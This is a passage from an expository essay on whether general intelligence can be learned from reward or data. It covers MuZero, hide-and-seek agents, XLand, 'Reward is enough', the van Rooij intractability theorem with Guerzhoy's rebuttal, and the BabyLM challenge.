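The rules are the most specific of these ingredients. AlphaZero uses them to calculate where each simulated move leads and who has won. People also need to be told the rules of chess, but most of life doesn't come with rules they can simulate exactly. DeepMind removed this advantage in 2019 with MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves well enough to plan ahead. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and also did extremely well on Atari games. Marcus had expected that handling both kinds of game would take a broader set of built-in machinery, but MuZero did it with a single algorithm that still used tree search.

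Convolution is much less specific, since it also works for photographs. It suits Go very well because a pattern of stones usually means the same thing anywhere on the board. It suits chess less well, because a queen can cross the whole board and a pawn's options depend on its row, yet AlphaZero mastered chess with it. DeepMind had also told AlphaGo Zero that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference. AlphaZero didn't use this information and still beat AlphaGo Zero in their match.

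Tree search would help with any problem where a system can predict the results of its actions and has a manageable number to choose from. It suits games in which two players take turns and both see everything. Marcus points out that other games demand different skills, such as forming coalitions in Diplomacy, or acting and understanding what others are thinking in charades. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. This is fair, but AlphaZero was general only across three similar games, and it needed retraining even to play on a board of another size.

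Marcus is right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate. His argument supports the weak reading of the claim about architecture but gives little support to the strong one. He doubts that people are born with AlphaZero's kind of tree search and thinks they probably learn to look ahead. If so, AlphaZero reached superhuman play with an architecture different from the human one.

### Competition as a teacher

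In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so the task gets harder at a suitable pace. But an agent that trains only on chess can learn only chess. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) tested whether competition could lead agents to new skills in a simulated physical world. An autocurriculum is a series of challenges that competitors create for each other without a teacher.

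The agents played hide-and-seek in teams of one to three, among random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. They could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned a reward. After that, each hider got +1 at every step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for leaving the play area, but earned nothing for touching a box or ramp.

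Six strategies appeared in turn:

1. Seekers chased hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them.
3. After about 100 million, seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and climbed in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million, seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" on it to the shelter.
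6. Hiders learned to lock all the boxes before they built their shelter.

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Surfing was possible because the simulation let agents move themselves without touching the ground, and any box they held moved with them.

In Avida, EQU evolved only when people had chosen rewards for some of the simpler functions. Hide-and-seek is an advance on this because opponents made each new skill worth learning. Seekers had no use for ramps until hiders built shelters, and hiders had no reason to lock ramps until seekers used them. In comparison runs, the researchers rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for winning. These agents moved boxes a lot only when the researchers defined "unfamiliar" by the positions of the boxes.

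The agents' success still depended heavily on the researchers' design. The researchers provided the ramps and locks, and small changes to the design, such as how locking worked, could greatly increase the number of games needed. Fewer strategies appeared when the starting layouts varied less. The researchers also gave the agents the position, speed and size of every visible object, so the agents did not have to learn to recognise objects in an image. Representations of objects are the first item on Marcus's list of structures that AI may need built in. Baker and colleagues did not expect agents to go beyond the six strategies in this game.

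To find out whether the agents had learned anything they could use elsewhere, the researchers trained them further on five tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with untrained agents and with agents rewarded for exploring.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Find the order in which boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
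| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have gone out of sight | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, but slower to learn |

The last result counts most against the idea that such training produces human-like minds. These agents had built shelters in millions of games, but their experience did not help when they had to protect a cylinder instead of themselves. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, acknowledged on its website that a small amount of further training did not enable the agents to reuse this skill elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suspected that the network stored its skills in a tangled form that further training could not easily separate. A person who had built many such shelters would hardly need to start from scratch to protect a cylinder, although people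 also find it hard to apply what they learn to new problems.

### XLand

If agents trained on one game learn skills that work only in that game, an obvious remedy is to train them on many. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated world in which DeepMind could generate huge numbers of games automatically. A goal combines simple relations between players, objects and floors, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one" or "see the opponent". Each game also has its own landscape and other players with their own goals. The agent sees the world as an image and receives a description of its goal, but it is not told when it is earning a reward.

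At any given moment, most games are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much. The system therefore tested each candidate game ten times and used it only if the agent did not yet score highly but usually did better than random actions, and if random actions alone could not succeed. The games became harder as the agent improved. The researchers trained five generations of agents, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

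The final agent earned at least some reward in every test game that a person could solve, although it had trained on none of them. This standard is lenient, because one rewarded moment in a two-minute game was enough to meet it. On a set of hand-designed games, the agent averaged 585 points out of 900. It kept getting better at both hiding and seeking, even though hide-and-seek was not among its training games. It had probably learned the necessary skills in games where one player had to see another who was busy with something else.

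In one test, the agent had to reach an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation it never met in training. It threw objects until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up. The researchers admit that throwing objects may have been just a general habit when the agent did not know what to do. Trying things at random and noticing what works can still be a useful habit.

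The network's structure and the choice of training games both mattered. In one series of tests, replacing a network designed to focus on goals with a simpler one reduced scores by about 30%, and then choosing games at random reduced them by about another 65%. Learning also took far more experience than a person has. In another test, agents needed 16 billion steps, or 68 years of continuous play at normal speed, to earn a reward in 84% of games. Further training on a single new game took about 30 minutes of computing but covered 100 million steps, or five months of play.

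DeepMind's next agent, AdA (2023), trained in an enlarged XLand and learned to work out unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as people do. SIMA 2, from November 2025, can follow instructions in commercial video games, including some it was not trained on. But its designers began with human knowledge instead of reward alone. They used Gemini, a language model, and trained the agent on recordings of human players before it practised on its own.

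### "Reward is enough"

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a bold case for this kind of training in "Reward is enough". Their hypothesis, quoted in TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence*, is that intelligence and its associated abilities serve "the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". On this view, perception, memory, language and social skill exist because they help an agent get more reward.

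The paper also argues that a sufficiently powerful agent that keeps improving its total reward must eventually acquire any ability its environment repeatedly requires, so one reward in one complex environment could produce general intelligence. For example, to keep a kitchen as clean as possible, a robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty dishes, remember where things belong, understand conversations that help it predict a mess, and persuade children to make less mess.

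Researchers more often give each ability its own objective, such as labelling images or predicting text. Sutton has criticised language models because they learn to imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Slides from a McGill University lecture on *Reward is Enough* list "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title. This version puts more emphasis on the environment, which has to be rich enough to require those abilities. The paper offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

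In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless and complained that it rests on repeated assertion. This is a fair criticism of the claim about explanation, because for almost any behaviour one can invent a reward that it maximises. The claim about building intelligence is easier to test, and hide-and-seek is a small test of it. The agents acquired the abilities that their environment required, but they could use them only in the form required there.

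### Specifying the reward and the environment

In practice, designing a reward and an environment that would produce human abilities may be as hard as designing the abilities themselves. TechTalks accepts evolution, with survival as the reward, as proof that reward can work in principle, but considers repeating it impractical. For example, the kitchen robot would need a suitable body, because people built kitchens for human hands and human height. Its reward for cleanliness would also have to include much of what people want from a kitchen, because removing all the food would make the kitchen cleaner. Engineers can add human feedback or prior knowledge, but then the abilities no longer come from reward alone.

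Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a scalar reward is a single number, whereas people and animals have to balance food, safety, company and much else. A supporter of the hypothesis can answer that one number can combine several goals, for example by giving two points for cleanliness and five for keeping the family fed. But someone has to choose those weights, and the right ones change with circumstances.

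The objection about the environment has good replies. A simulation needs to include only what affects the agent, so TechTalks sets far too high a standard when it claims that any simulation coarser than the quantum scale would be inaccurate. Designers also don't have to write every challenge by hand. In hide-and-seek, the opponents provided the challenges, and XLand generated its own games. Engineers could also train agents in the real world instead of a simulation.

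These replies work best for skills such as navigation and using tools. Language and social understanding depend on a community that already has them, and life in groups may have been one of the pressures that enlarged the human brain. An agent could face this pressure by interacting with real people, but it would learn more slowly than in a simulation. The 68 years of play in XLand took days of computing because a simulation can run faster than real time, but people can't talk any faster than they already do. Many copies of an agent could talk to people at once and pool what they learn, though they would need an enormous number of patient partners. Human text is much easier to get the same knowledge from, which helps explain why DeepMind built SIMA 2 on a language model.

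### Preparing for what nobody foresaw

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, raise a different objection, which would apply even if someone had found a good reward. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't even list them all. Lehman and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning handles only risk. An agent usually learns to maximise the expected value of

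*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This expected value is an average over the situations that occur in training. The method assumes that the world will stay the same afterwards, so a situation that nobody thought to include has no effect on what the agent learns.

Suppose agent A scores 10 in every situation its designers foresaw but fails completely after some unforeseen change, while agent B scores 9 both before and after it. Training will select A. It would select A even if the designers knew that the change had a 5% chance of happening, because A's average score would be 9.5. In evolution, complete failure means extinction. If the change has a 5% chance of happening in each generation, a lineage like A has only a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 generations.

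Evolution therefore tends to leave behind lineages that have survived many surprises. Lehman and colleagues call this "diversify-and-filter": species keep developing new ways of living, which also create new problems for their neighbours, and those that can't cope die out. One of their examples is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s and outcompeted native species. They contrast this process with "anticipate-and-train", where engineers collect the problems they can foresee, train one system on them and release it into a changing world. They doubt that a self-driving system trained only in the United States could drive in Britain without further training, as human visitors regularly do.

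The comparison makes evolution look somewhat better than it is. Zebra mussels have succeeded, but most species that ever lived are extinct, including many that had survived earlier changes. Evolution has no foresight either. In the example above, A's descendants would outbreed B's before the change, so B's would survive only if something kept the population varied, such as the two groups living apart. A traveller's ability to drive on the other side of the road depends mostly on learning and reasoning within one lifetime. Evolution produced the brain that can do this, but perhaps engineers could build a comparable learner without imitating evolution.

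One reply is that large networks trained on enough variety will learn to cope with new situations as a by-product. XLand is some evidence for this, since its agent managed without a ramp even though it had trained only in worlds where the upper floors were accessible. But the slab and the freezing tool were familiar to the agent, and the researchers had chosen the building blocks of every world. Another reply is meta-learning, in which a system such as AdA trains on so many different tasks that it learns how to adapt. Lehman and colleagues accept that meta-learning could meet their criticism in theory but argue that it doesn't in practice.

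They leave open the possibility that machines could acquire this kind of robustness. They suggest that researchers add diversification and filtering to machine learning, or let computers search for the architectures and learning rules that people now design. In 2025, DeepMind reported that such a search had found a reinforcement learning rule that outperformed hand-designed ones on Atari games. People still selected the environments used to evaluate each rule.

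Progress on this problem is hard to measure because developers can train for a surprise once researchers have written a test for it. A fair test would have to expose a finished system to changes its makers could not have predicted, and repeat this with new changes for years.

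## A claimed proof that human-like behaviour cannot be learned from data

Lehman and colleagues doubt that current training prepares machines for surprises, but accept that better methods might. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning roughly that it would take an impossible amount of computation. If they are right, larger computers and better learning methods will not help.

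Iris van Rooij and her co-authors accept that the mind is a form of computation, so they allow that a machine could think like a person in principle. But they deny that anyone can build one in practice by machine learning, at least in the next few decades. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia.

### The learning problem

Van Rooij and her co-authors imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. She can collect examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The researchers deliberately made her task easier than a real engineer's, reasoning that if the easier task is intractable, the real one must be too.

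A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and a behaviour is a string of some other fixed length. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. The examples come from a probability distribution *D*, which determines how often each situation and behaviour turns up. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

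Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

In a randomly drawn situation, the program must be slightly more likely than a random guess to choose something a person might do. If there are eight possible behaviours and a person might show two of them in any given situation, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/*nᵈ* for some fixed *d*. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the margin is 1/10,000, so a success rate of 25.01% is enough. The learning method needs to produce such a program only with some probability *δ*(*n*), which can be just as small.

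### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size, *n*, such as *n*³. At a billion steps per second, a method that needs *n*³ steps takes a thousandth of a second when *n* is 100. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes 13 days when *n* is 50 and about 40 trillion years when *n* is 100.

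Van Rooij and colleagues show that Ingenia's problem is intractable in the sense of being NP-hard. A tractable method for an NP-hard problem would also give a tractable method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a timetable without clashes. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The theorem therefore depends on a version of this conjecture that also covers methods that use random choices.

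The difficulty lies in finding the program, not in running it. The theorem holds even if every program Ingenia considers runs quickly.

### How the proof works

The proof connects Ingenia's problem to another one, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the examples are pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* has *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. Someone guarantees that one of these is true:

- some fast program of at most *k* bits predicts *y* from *x* correctly every time;
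- no program of at most *k* bits is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to tell which. The second limit is barely above one half. If *c* is 0.5 and *n* is 10,000, it exceeds one half by 1/2¹⁰⁰, or less than one part in 10³⁰.

Perfect-vs-Chance is harder than it looks, despite the large gap between a perfect predictor and a useless one, because the program has to be found. The output of a short program can look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't know the program, and there are about 2ᵏ programs to try. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, again in the sense of being NP-hard.

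Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method that solved her problem. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour that goes with it. There are two possible behaviours, so guessing succeeds half the time. Set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method on the examples to get a program.
3. Test that program on new examples and record how often it is right.
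4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If the best program is clearly better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will eventually find one that beats guessing. A method that succeeds only once in 100 attempts has less than a 1% chance of failing 500 times in a row. If no good program exists, the method can't find one, however often it runs. Testing is also quick, because 250,000 new examples are enough to tell a score of 51% from 50%. With that many examples, luck typically changes a score by only about 0.1 percentage points.

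All these steps are tractable, so a tractable solution to Ingenia's problem would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable too. If P ≠ NP, Hirahara's result rules this out, so Ingenia's learning method cannot exist.

### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy", which looks human-like but isn't. They argue that its makers must have used a tractable method or stopped an intractable one early, and that neither solves the learning problem. On this view, the system will be wrong in exponentially many situations, and anyone who finds it very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

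They apply the same conclusion to abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each must also work in an unlimited range of situations. Building a mind piece by piece would not help either. If engineers could tractably both make the pieces and join them, they would have a tractable way to make the whole, which the theorem rules out.

These conclusions are hard to reconcile with how little the theorem requires. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so guessing would match a person's move about 3% of the time. Maia, which learned from human games, matches more than half of people's moves, and Stockfish, which was not trained to imitate people, matches at least a third. Language models predict the next word of human text far better than chance. Van Rooij and her colleagues regard chess as a special case because its board and rules never change, but the mathematics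 of their proof makes no exception for it.

The theorem is about how the difficulty of learning grows with the size of the input, so success at one size doesn't contradict it. In principle, learning could work for chess positions and short texts but be infeasible for longer descriptions of real life. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't establish the size at which learning becomes infeasible, and it can't show that a particular existing system is a decoy.

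The conclusion about human-level systems also would not follow from a valid proof. Ingenia's program succeeds only if it does what a person might do, so the proof would rule out learning human-like behaviour from examples but not human-level capability.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof has a more basic flaw, because it uses *D* for two different things. In the description of Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly generate examples.

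The switch happens in step 1 above. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people, yet the proof assumes that Ingenia's method will work on them. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on them completely. Her success with people would then imply nothing about Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

The appendix to the original paper does require a method that works "regardless of the distribution". With this requirement the proof is valid, but it is no longer specifically about human behaviour. It shows that no fast method can learn every rule that a short, fast program can follow. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known for decades that some easily computed rules are not learnable.

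He uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, to show that the proof must be wrong somewhere. The proof would be the same if *D* were the distribution of ImageNet photographs and their labels, so it would imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. But a convolutional network learned to do it well in 2012.

One could reply that ImageNet is a single collection of limited size, while intractability concerns what happens as problems grow. Guerzhoy's other example is harder to answer. Learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale is easy for images of any size, but the proof would also apply to this task.

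The same mistake is possible with other NP-hard problems. One of them, SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing "true" or "false" for each of its variables. SAT is intractable in general but easy if every clause of the formula contains only two variables, so showing that a particular family of formulas is hard requires examining that family. Guerzhoy argues that this also applies to human behaviour, and that the theorem therefore sets no lower limit on the difficulty of Ingenia's real task. The theorem's version of the task is easier because her data are perfect, but harder because she has to learn every possible distribution.

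*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues more broadly that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern deterministic and fully general solutions. That claim is too strong, since modern encryption relies on problems that are hard in practice. The Ingenia theorem covers even methods that use chance and succeed only occasionally, so only the post's objection about full generality applies to it.

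### No free lunch

The No Free Lunch theorem, which Marcus used to argue that no learner can be a blank slate, explains why it is so hard for a learner to be general. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four two-bit situations (00, 01, 10 and 11). There are 16 possible rules. A learner has seen the correct answers for three situations and has to predict the fourth. Two of the 16 rules fit what it has seen, but they disagree about the fourth, so any prediction is right under one rule and wrong under the other.

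The same is true for situations of any length. Averaged over all possible rules, every learner, including one that guesses, does equally well on situations it has not seen. A learner can do better only if some rules are more likely than others and its inductive bias favours the likely ones.

In the lecture notes *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, Grigoryan (2026) warns that the theorem does not rule out a better algorithm for a particular problem, though people often misread it that way. For example, convolutional networks learn photographs well because their bias suits photographs, but they would have no advantage on random images.

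The Ingenia theorem goes further than No Free Lunch in one respect, because it concerns rules that a short, fast program can follow. Most of the rules in the No Free Lunch average have no pattern, so nobody can learn them. A preference for short programs is a sensible bias, but the Ingenia theorem implies that no fast method can always find the right program, so a learner needs a more specific bias.

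According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language studies, van Rooij said in a talk that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A good inductive bias is such an assumption, so the result as she stated it does not rule out learning with one. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find a suitable bias for human behaviour, but notes that nobody has proved they won't.

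### Two rules for 100-bit situations

Suppose each situation has 100 bits. There are

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

of them. A learner that only memorised answers could see a billion examples and still know the answer to less than one situation in 10²¹. Whether a better learner can succeed depends on the rule.

Take a rule that gives the first bit of the situation as the answer. Suppose the learner expects the answer to be a copy of one of the 100 bits, but does not know which. In a random example, each wrong bit has a 50% chance of matching the answer anyway. After 14 examples, the expected number of wrong bits that have matched every time is

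99 ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.006

so the learner has almost certainly found the rule. It can now answer all 1.3 × 10³⁰ situations correctly, after seeing only 14.

The other rule uses a keyed hash, a function that scrambles its input in a way that depends on a secret 128-bit key. The answer is the first bit of the result. Anyone with the key can calculate it almost instantly with a short program, but without the key the answers look like coin flips.

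More data would not solve this. About 150 examples are enough to rule out practically every key except the right one, so the learner soon has all the information it needs. But for a well-designed hash, nobody knows a way to find the key that is much faster than trying all 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, possibilities. A computer that tested a billion billion keys every second would need about 10 trillion years. (This depends on the security of the hash, which cryptographers have tested heavily but not proved.)

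A short, fast program can follow either rule, so the learner that the theorem rules out would have to be able to learn both. The impossibility of such a learner is unsurprising. The theorem does not establish which of the two rules human behaviour resembles, which is the important question for Ingenia.

### Is human behaviour hard to learn?

Much of human behaviour is clearly not like a keyed hash. People constantly predict each other's actions, usually much better than chance. What people see, say and do also has a lot of structure: images contain objects made of parts, sentences follow grammar, and chess players keep to the rules.

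The best argument that some human behaviour is hard to learn from data is that people can follow instructions. With enough time and paper, someone could calculate a keyed hash by hand, and nobody without the key could learn to predict the answers. Guerzhoy considers repairing the proof this way and raises several problems. People have limited working memory, so they would write down intermediate steps, and including these in the data would make learning easier. If the data left out the steps or the key, prediction might be impossible, but for a reason that has little to do with the human mind. The complicated procedures people carry out in practice also probably already exist as computer code, which a learner could study.

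Such cases would have to be very common for the theorem to hold, because the success condition averages over all situations. If a program could learn 99% of human behaviour and the other 1% were completely unpredictable, the program would still easily meet the condition. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that nearly all human behaviour is hard to learn.

That would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. One possible shortcut is to argue that human behaviour is varied enough to treat as arbitrary. The theorem covers only distributions from which a computer can quickly generate examples, and according to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested in a social media post that this restriction matters. The restriction excludes some distributions that human behaviour could not follow, but it still includes keyed hashes and countless others that have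 nothing to do with people.

### Evolution and childhood

Human minds exist, so some physical process produced them. Van Rooij and colleagues do not explain in their main text how evolution could have produced them if making minds is intractable, but they cite earlier work by some of the same researchers on how intractability affects claims about what can evolve.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses evolution to challenge arguments of this kind. He argues that if physical processes produced human minds, and producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps one that we observe only because we wouldn't be here otherwise. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such an event.

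Evolution produced one intelligent species on one planet, and it had no examples of human behaviour to match. It did not need a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, so its success is not evidence about whether P = NP. But evolution cannot have gone through all possible situations one at a time. Even if each situation could be described in 137 bits, that would take more steps than the 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimated for the whole of evolution, and real situations take far more bits to describe. Evolution must have exploited patterns in the world, had extraordinary luck, or both.

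Children are a closer comparison to Ingenia's program. They learn to behave like the people around them from a few years of examples, which shows that a learner with the right starting point can acquire human-like behaviour in a reasonable time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a child's brain starts with innate structure that suits human life, and a child would do no better than anyone else at learning a keyed hash.

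The theorem therefore supports only the weak reading of the claim about architecture, that every learner needs some inductive bias. Neither the theorem nor its proof shows whether that bias must be much like a child's, as the strong reading implies, or whether one that engineers already know how to build would be enough.

### What survives

Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared as a preprint in 2024. In his later paper he lists it as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the peer-reviewed journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply.

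If Guerzhoy's objection is correct, as it seems to be, nobody has proved that machines cannot learn human-like behaviour. Guerzhoy also says that he has not proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and her co-authors that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable.

Van Rooij and colleagues rightly warn against inferring feasibility from possibility. Even if the mind is a computation, engineers may never find the right program. But van Rooij and colleagues go too far when they require anyone who calls success inevitable to show a method that provably works. Very little engineering comes with such a proof, and a method has to work only in the world we live in. Someone who predicts success does still need evidence about particular methods, such as how their results improve with more data.

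Their objection to using AI systems as explanations of the mind also stands, because it doesn't depend on the theorem. They reject what they call "makeism", the view that building a mind would be enough to explain it. In remarks published by Radboud University, van Rooij and Olivia Guest compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone knew what caused them.

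Van Rooij and her co-authors stated their claim precisely enough for someone to find the error, which makes this debate easier to assess than most disputes about AI. Guerzhoy sorts other sceptical arguments into five claims about human-level language: no computer could produce it, producing it would take too many steps, a model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data, language models cannot represent what it requires, and it isn't computation at all. He finds that surprisingly many of the arguments reduce to the claim about learning. No one has settled that claim mathematically, but researchers can test parts of it by training models on different amounts of data and measuring what the models learn.

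## Language models trained on as much text as a child hears

Children learn most of their language's grammar by about age five, without anyone explaining the rules. Many linguists take this as evidence that people are born with structure specific to language. This evidence would be much weaker if a general learner without that structure could learn the same grammar from the same amount of language. Researchers can now test this with language models by limiting the training text to what a child might hear.

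### Chomsky's argument

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to determine the grammar they end up with. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and their standard example is the yes/no question. Suppose a child hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" At least two rules would turn the statement into the question:

- move the first "is" to the front;
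- move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

The rules give different results only if the sentence contains another clause. From "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" and the second produces the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Children use the second rule, even though it requires dividing the sentence into phrases. The first looks simpler because a child could apply it by word order alone. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an experiment in which children used the second rule consistently from about age four and a half.

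The general argument has these steps:

1. A child has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears fits several of them.
3. Children reliably find the right one anyway.
4. So they must have a bias towards it.
5. That bias must be specific to language.

The fourth step is the weak reading of the claim about architecture. The fifth is a form of the strong reading. It doesn't follow from the fourth, because a bias that is useful for many things might also favour the right grammar. For example, a child who hears "Is it hungry?" could notice that "it" replaces all of "the dog that is barking". A general tendency to treat such groups of words as units would then lead the child to the right question.

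The second step is also open to doubt. Questions that distinguish the two rules are rare, and Yang and colleagues quote an estimate that they make up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children. But if those sentences average five words, a child who hears 10 million words hears two million sentences. Up to 2,000 of them could be such questions, and whether that is enough depends on the learner.

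### How much more text models use

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to an estimate that Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. This comes to fewer than 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained its language model Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is larger by a factor of

(15 × 10¹²) ÷ 10⁸ = 150,000.

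Software splits text into pieces called tokens for a model, and a long word may consist of several. English has very roughly four tokens for every three words, so the factor is closer to 110,000 when counted in words. Someone who heard 7 million words a year would need about 1.6 million years to hear as many as the model was trained on.

Children also get a lot that text leaves out, such as tone of voice, the objects people are talking about, and replies to what they say. Sight can't be essential, because blind children learn to talk. Text is easier than speech in one way, because it has spaces between words, while a child has to find the words in continuous speech.

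### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. One track allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years, and another allows 100 million. The organisers provide transcribed conversations, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. Since 2024, teams have been free to use other text within the same limits.

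The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover language understanding and knowledge of the world, and some newer ones measure how closely models resemble people. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes two of these newer tests. One compares a model's predictions with people's reading times, and the other compares the order in which models and children learn words.

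| Round | Word limit | Leading system | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 million | ELC-BERT | 80% |
| 2023 | 100 million | ELC-BERT | 85% |
| 2024 | 10 million | GPT-BERT | 81% |
| 2024 | 100 million | GPT-BERT | 86% |
| 2025 | 10 million | AMLM Hard Decay | 71% |
| 2025 | 100 million | Simple Diffusion | 77% |

The 2025 scores come from a review, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The same table lists GPT-BERT at 71% in the smaller track, where the organisers reported 81%, so the corresponding figure for AMLM Hard Decay may also be unreliable. The fourth round is taking place in 2026, with a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. Its organisers planned to hold the workshop in late October.

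In the first round, in 2023, ELC-BERT did slightly better on BLiMP than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) put GPT-BERT within 2.5 percentage points of the average person, who gets about 89%. But individuals sometimes slip, and the majority answer among the same people was right about 96% of the time, 10 points above GPT-BERT. Most models in the 2024 round also scored close to 50% on a test of everyday knowledge, about what guessing would score, and the best reached 58%.

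The early winners were also trained on their text far more times than a child could hear it. ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words more than 450 times and its 10 million words more than 2,000 times, for at least 45 billion and 20 billion words respectively. The organisers first argued that children can return to what they remember, but from 2025 they limited entries to the equivalent of ten passes. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that they consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, and that well-funded teams could afford more of them. The lower scores in 2025 suggest that repetition had contributed a lot to the earlier scores.

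### Where the gains came from

In 2023 the most successful change was to the architecture. The winner and the runner-up in the 100-million-word track both used LTG-BERT, which combines several small improvements to the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The winner, ELC-BERT, also let each layer draw on all the earlier ones, but Hu and colleagues report that later work achieved similar results without this.

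GPT-BERT built on the same architecture in 2024 but changed the training objective. Models like GPT learn to predict the next word from the words before it, while models like BERT learn to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. GPT-BERT learns both tasks, and worked well with seven parts blank-filling to one part next-word prediction. Its training text also differed from the organisers' collection, with two thirds coming from educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-like passages written by a much larger language model. GPT-BERT may therefore have benefited indirectly from far more than 100 million words.

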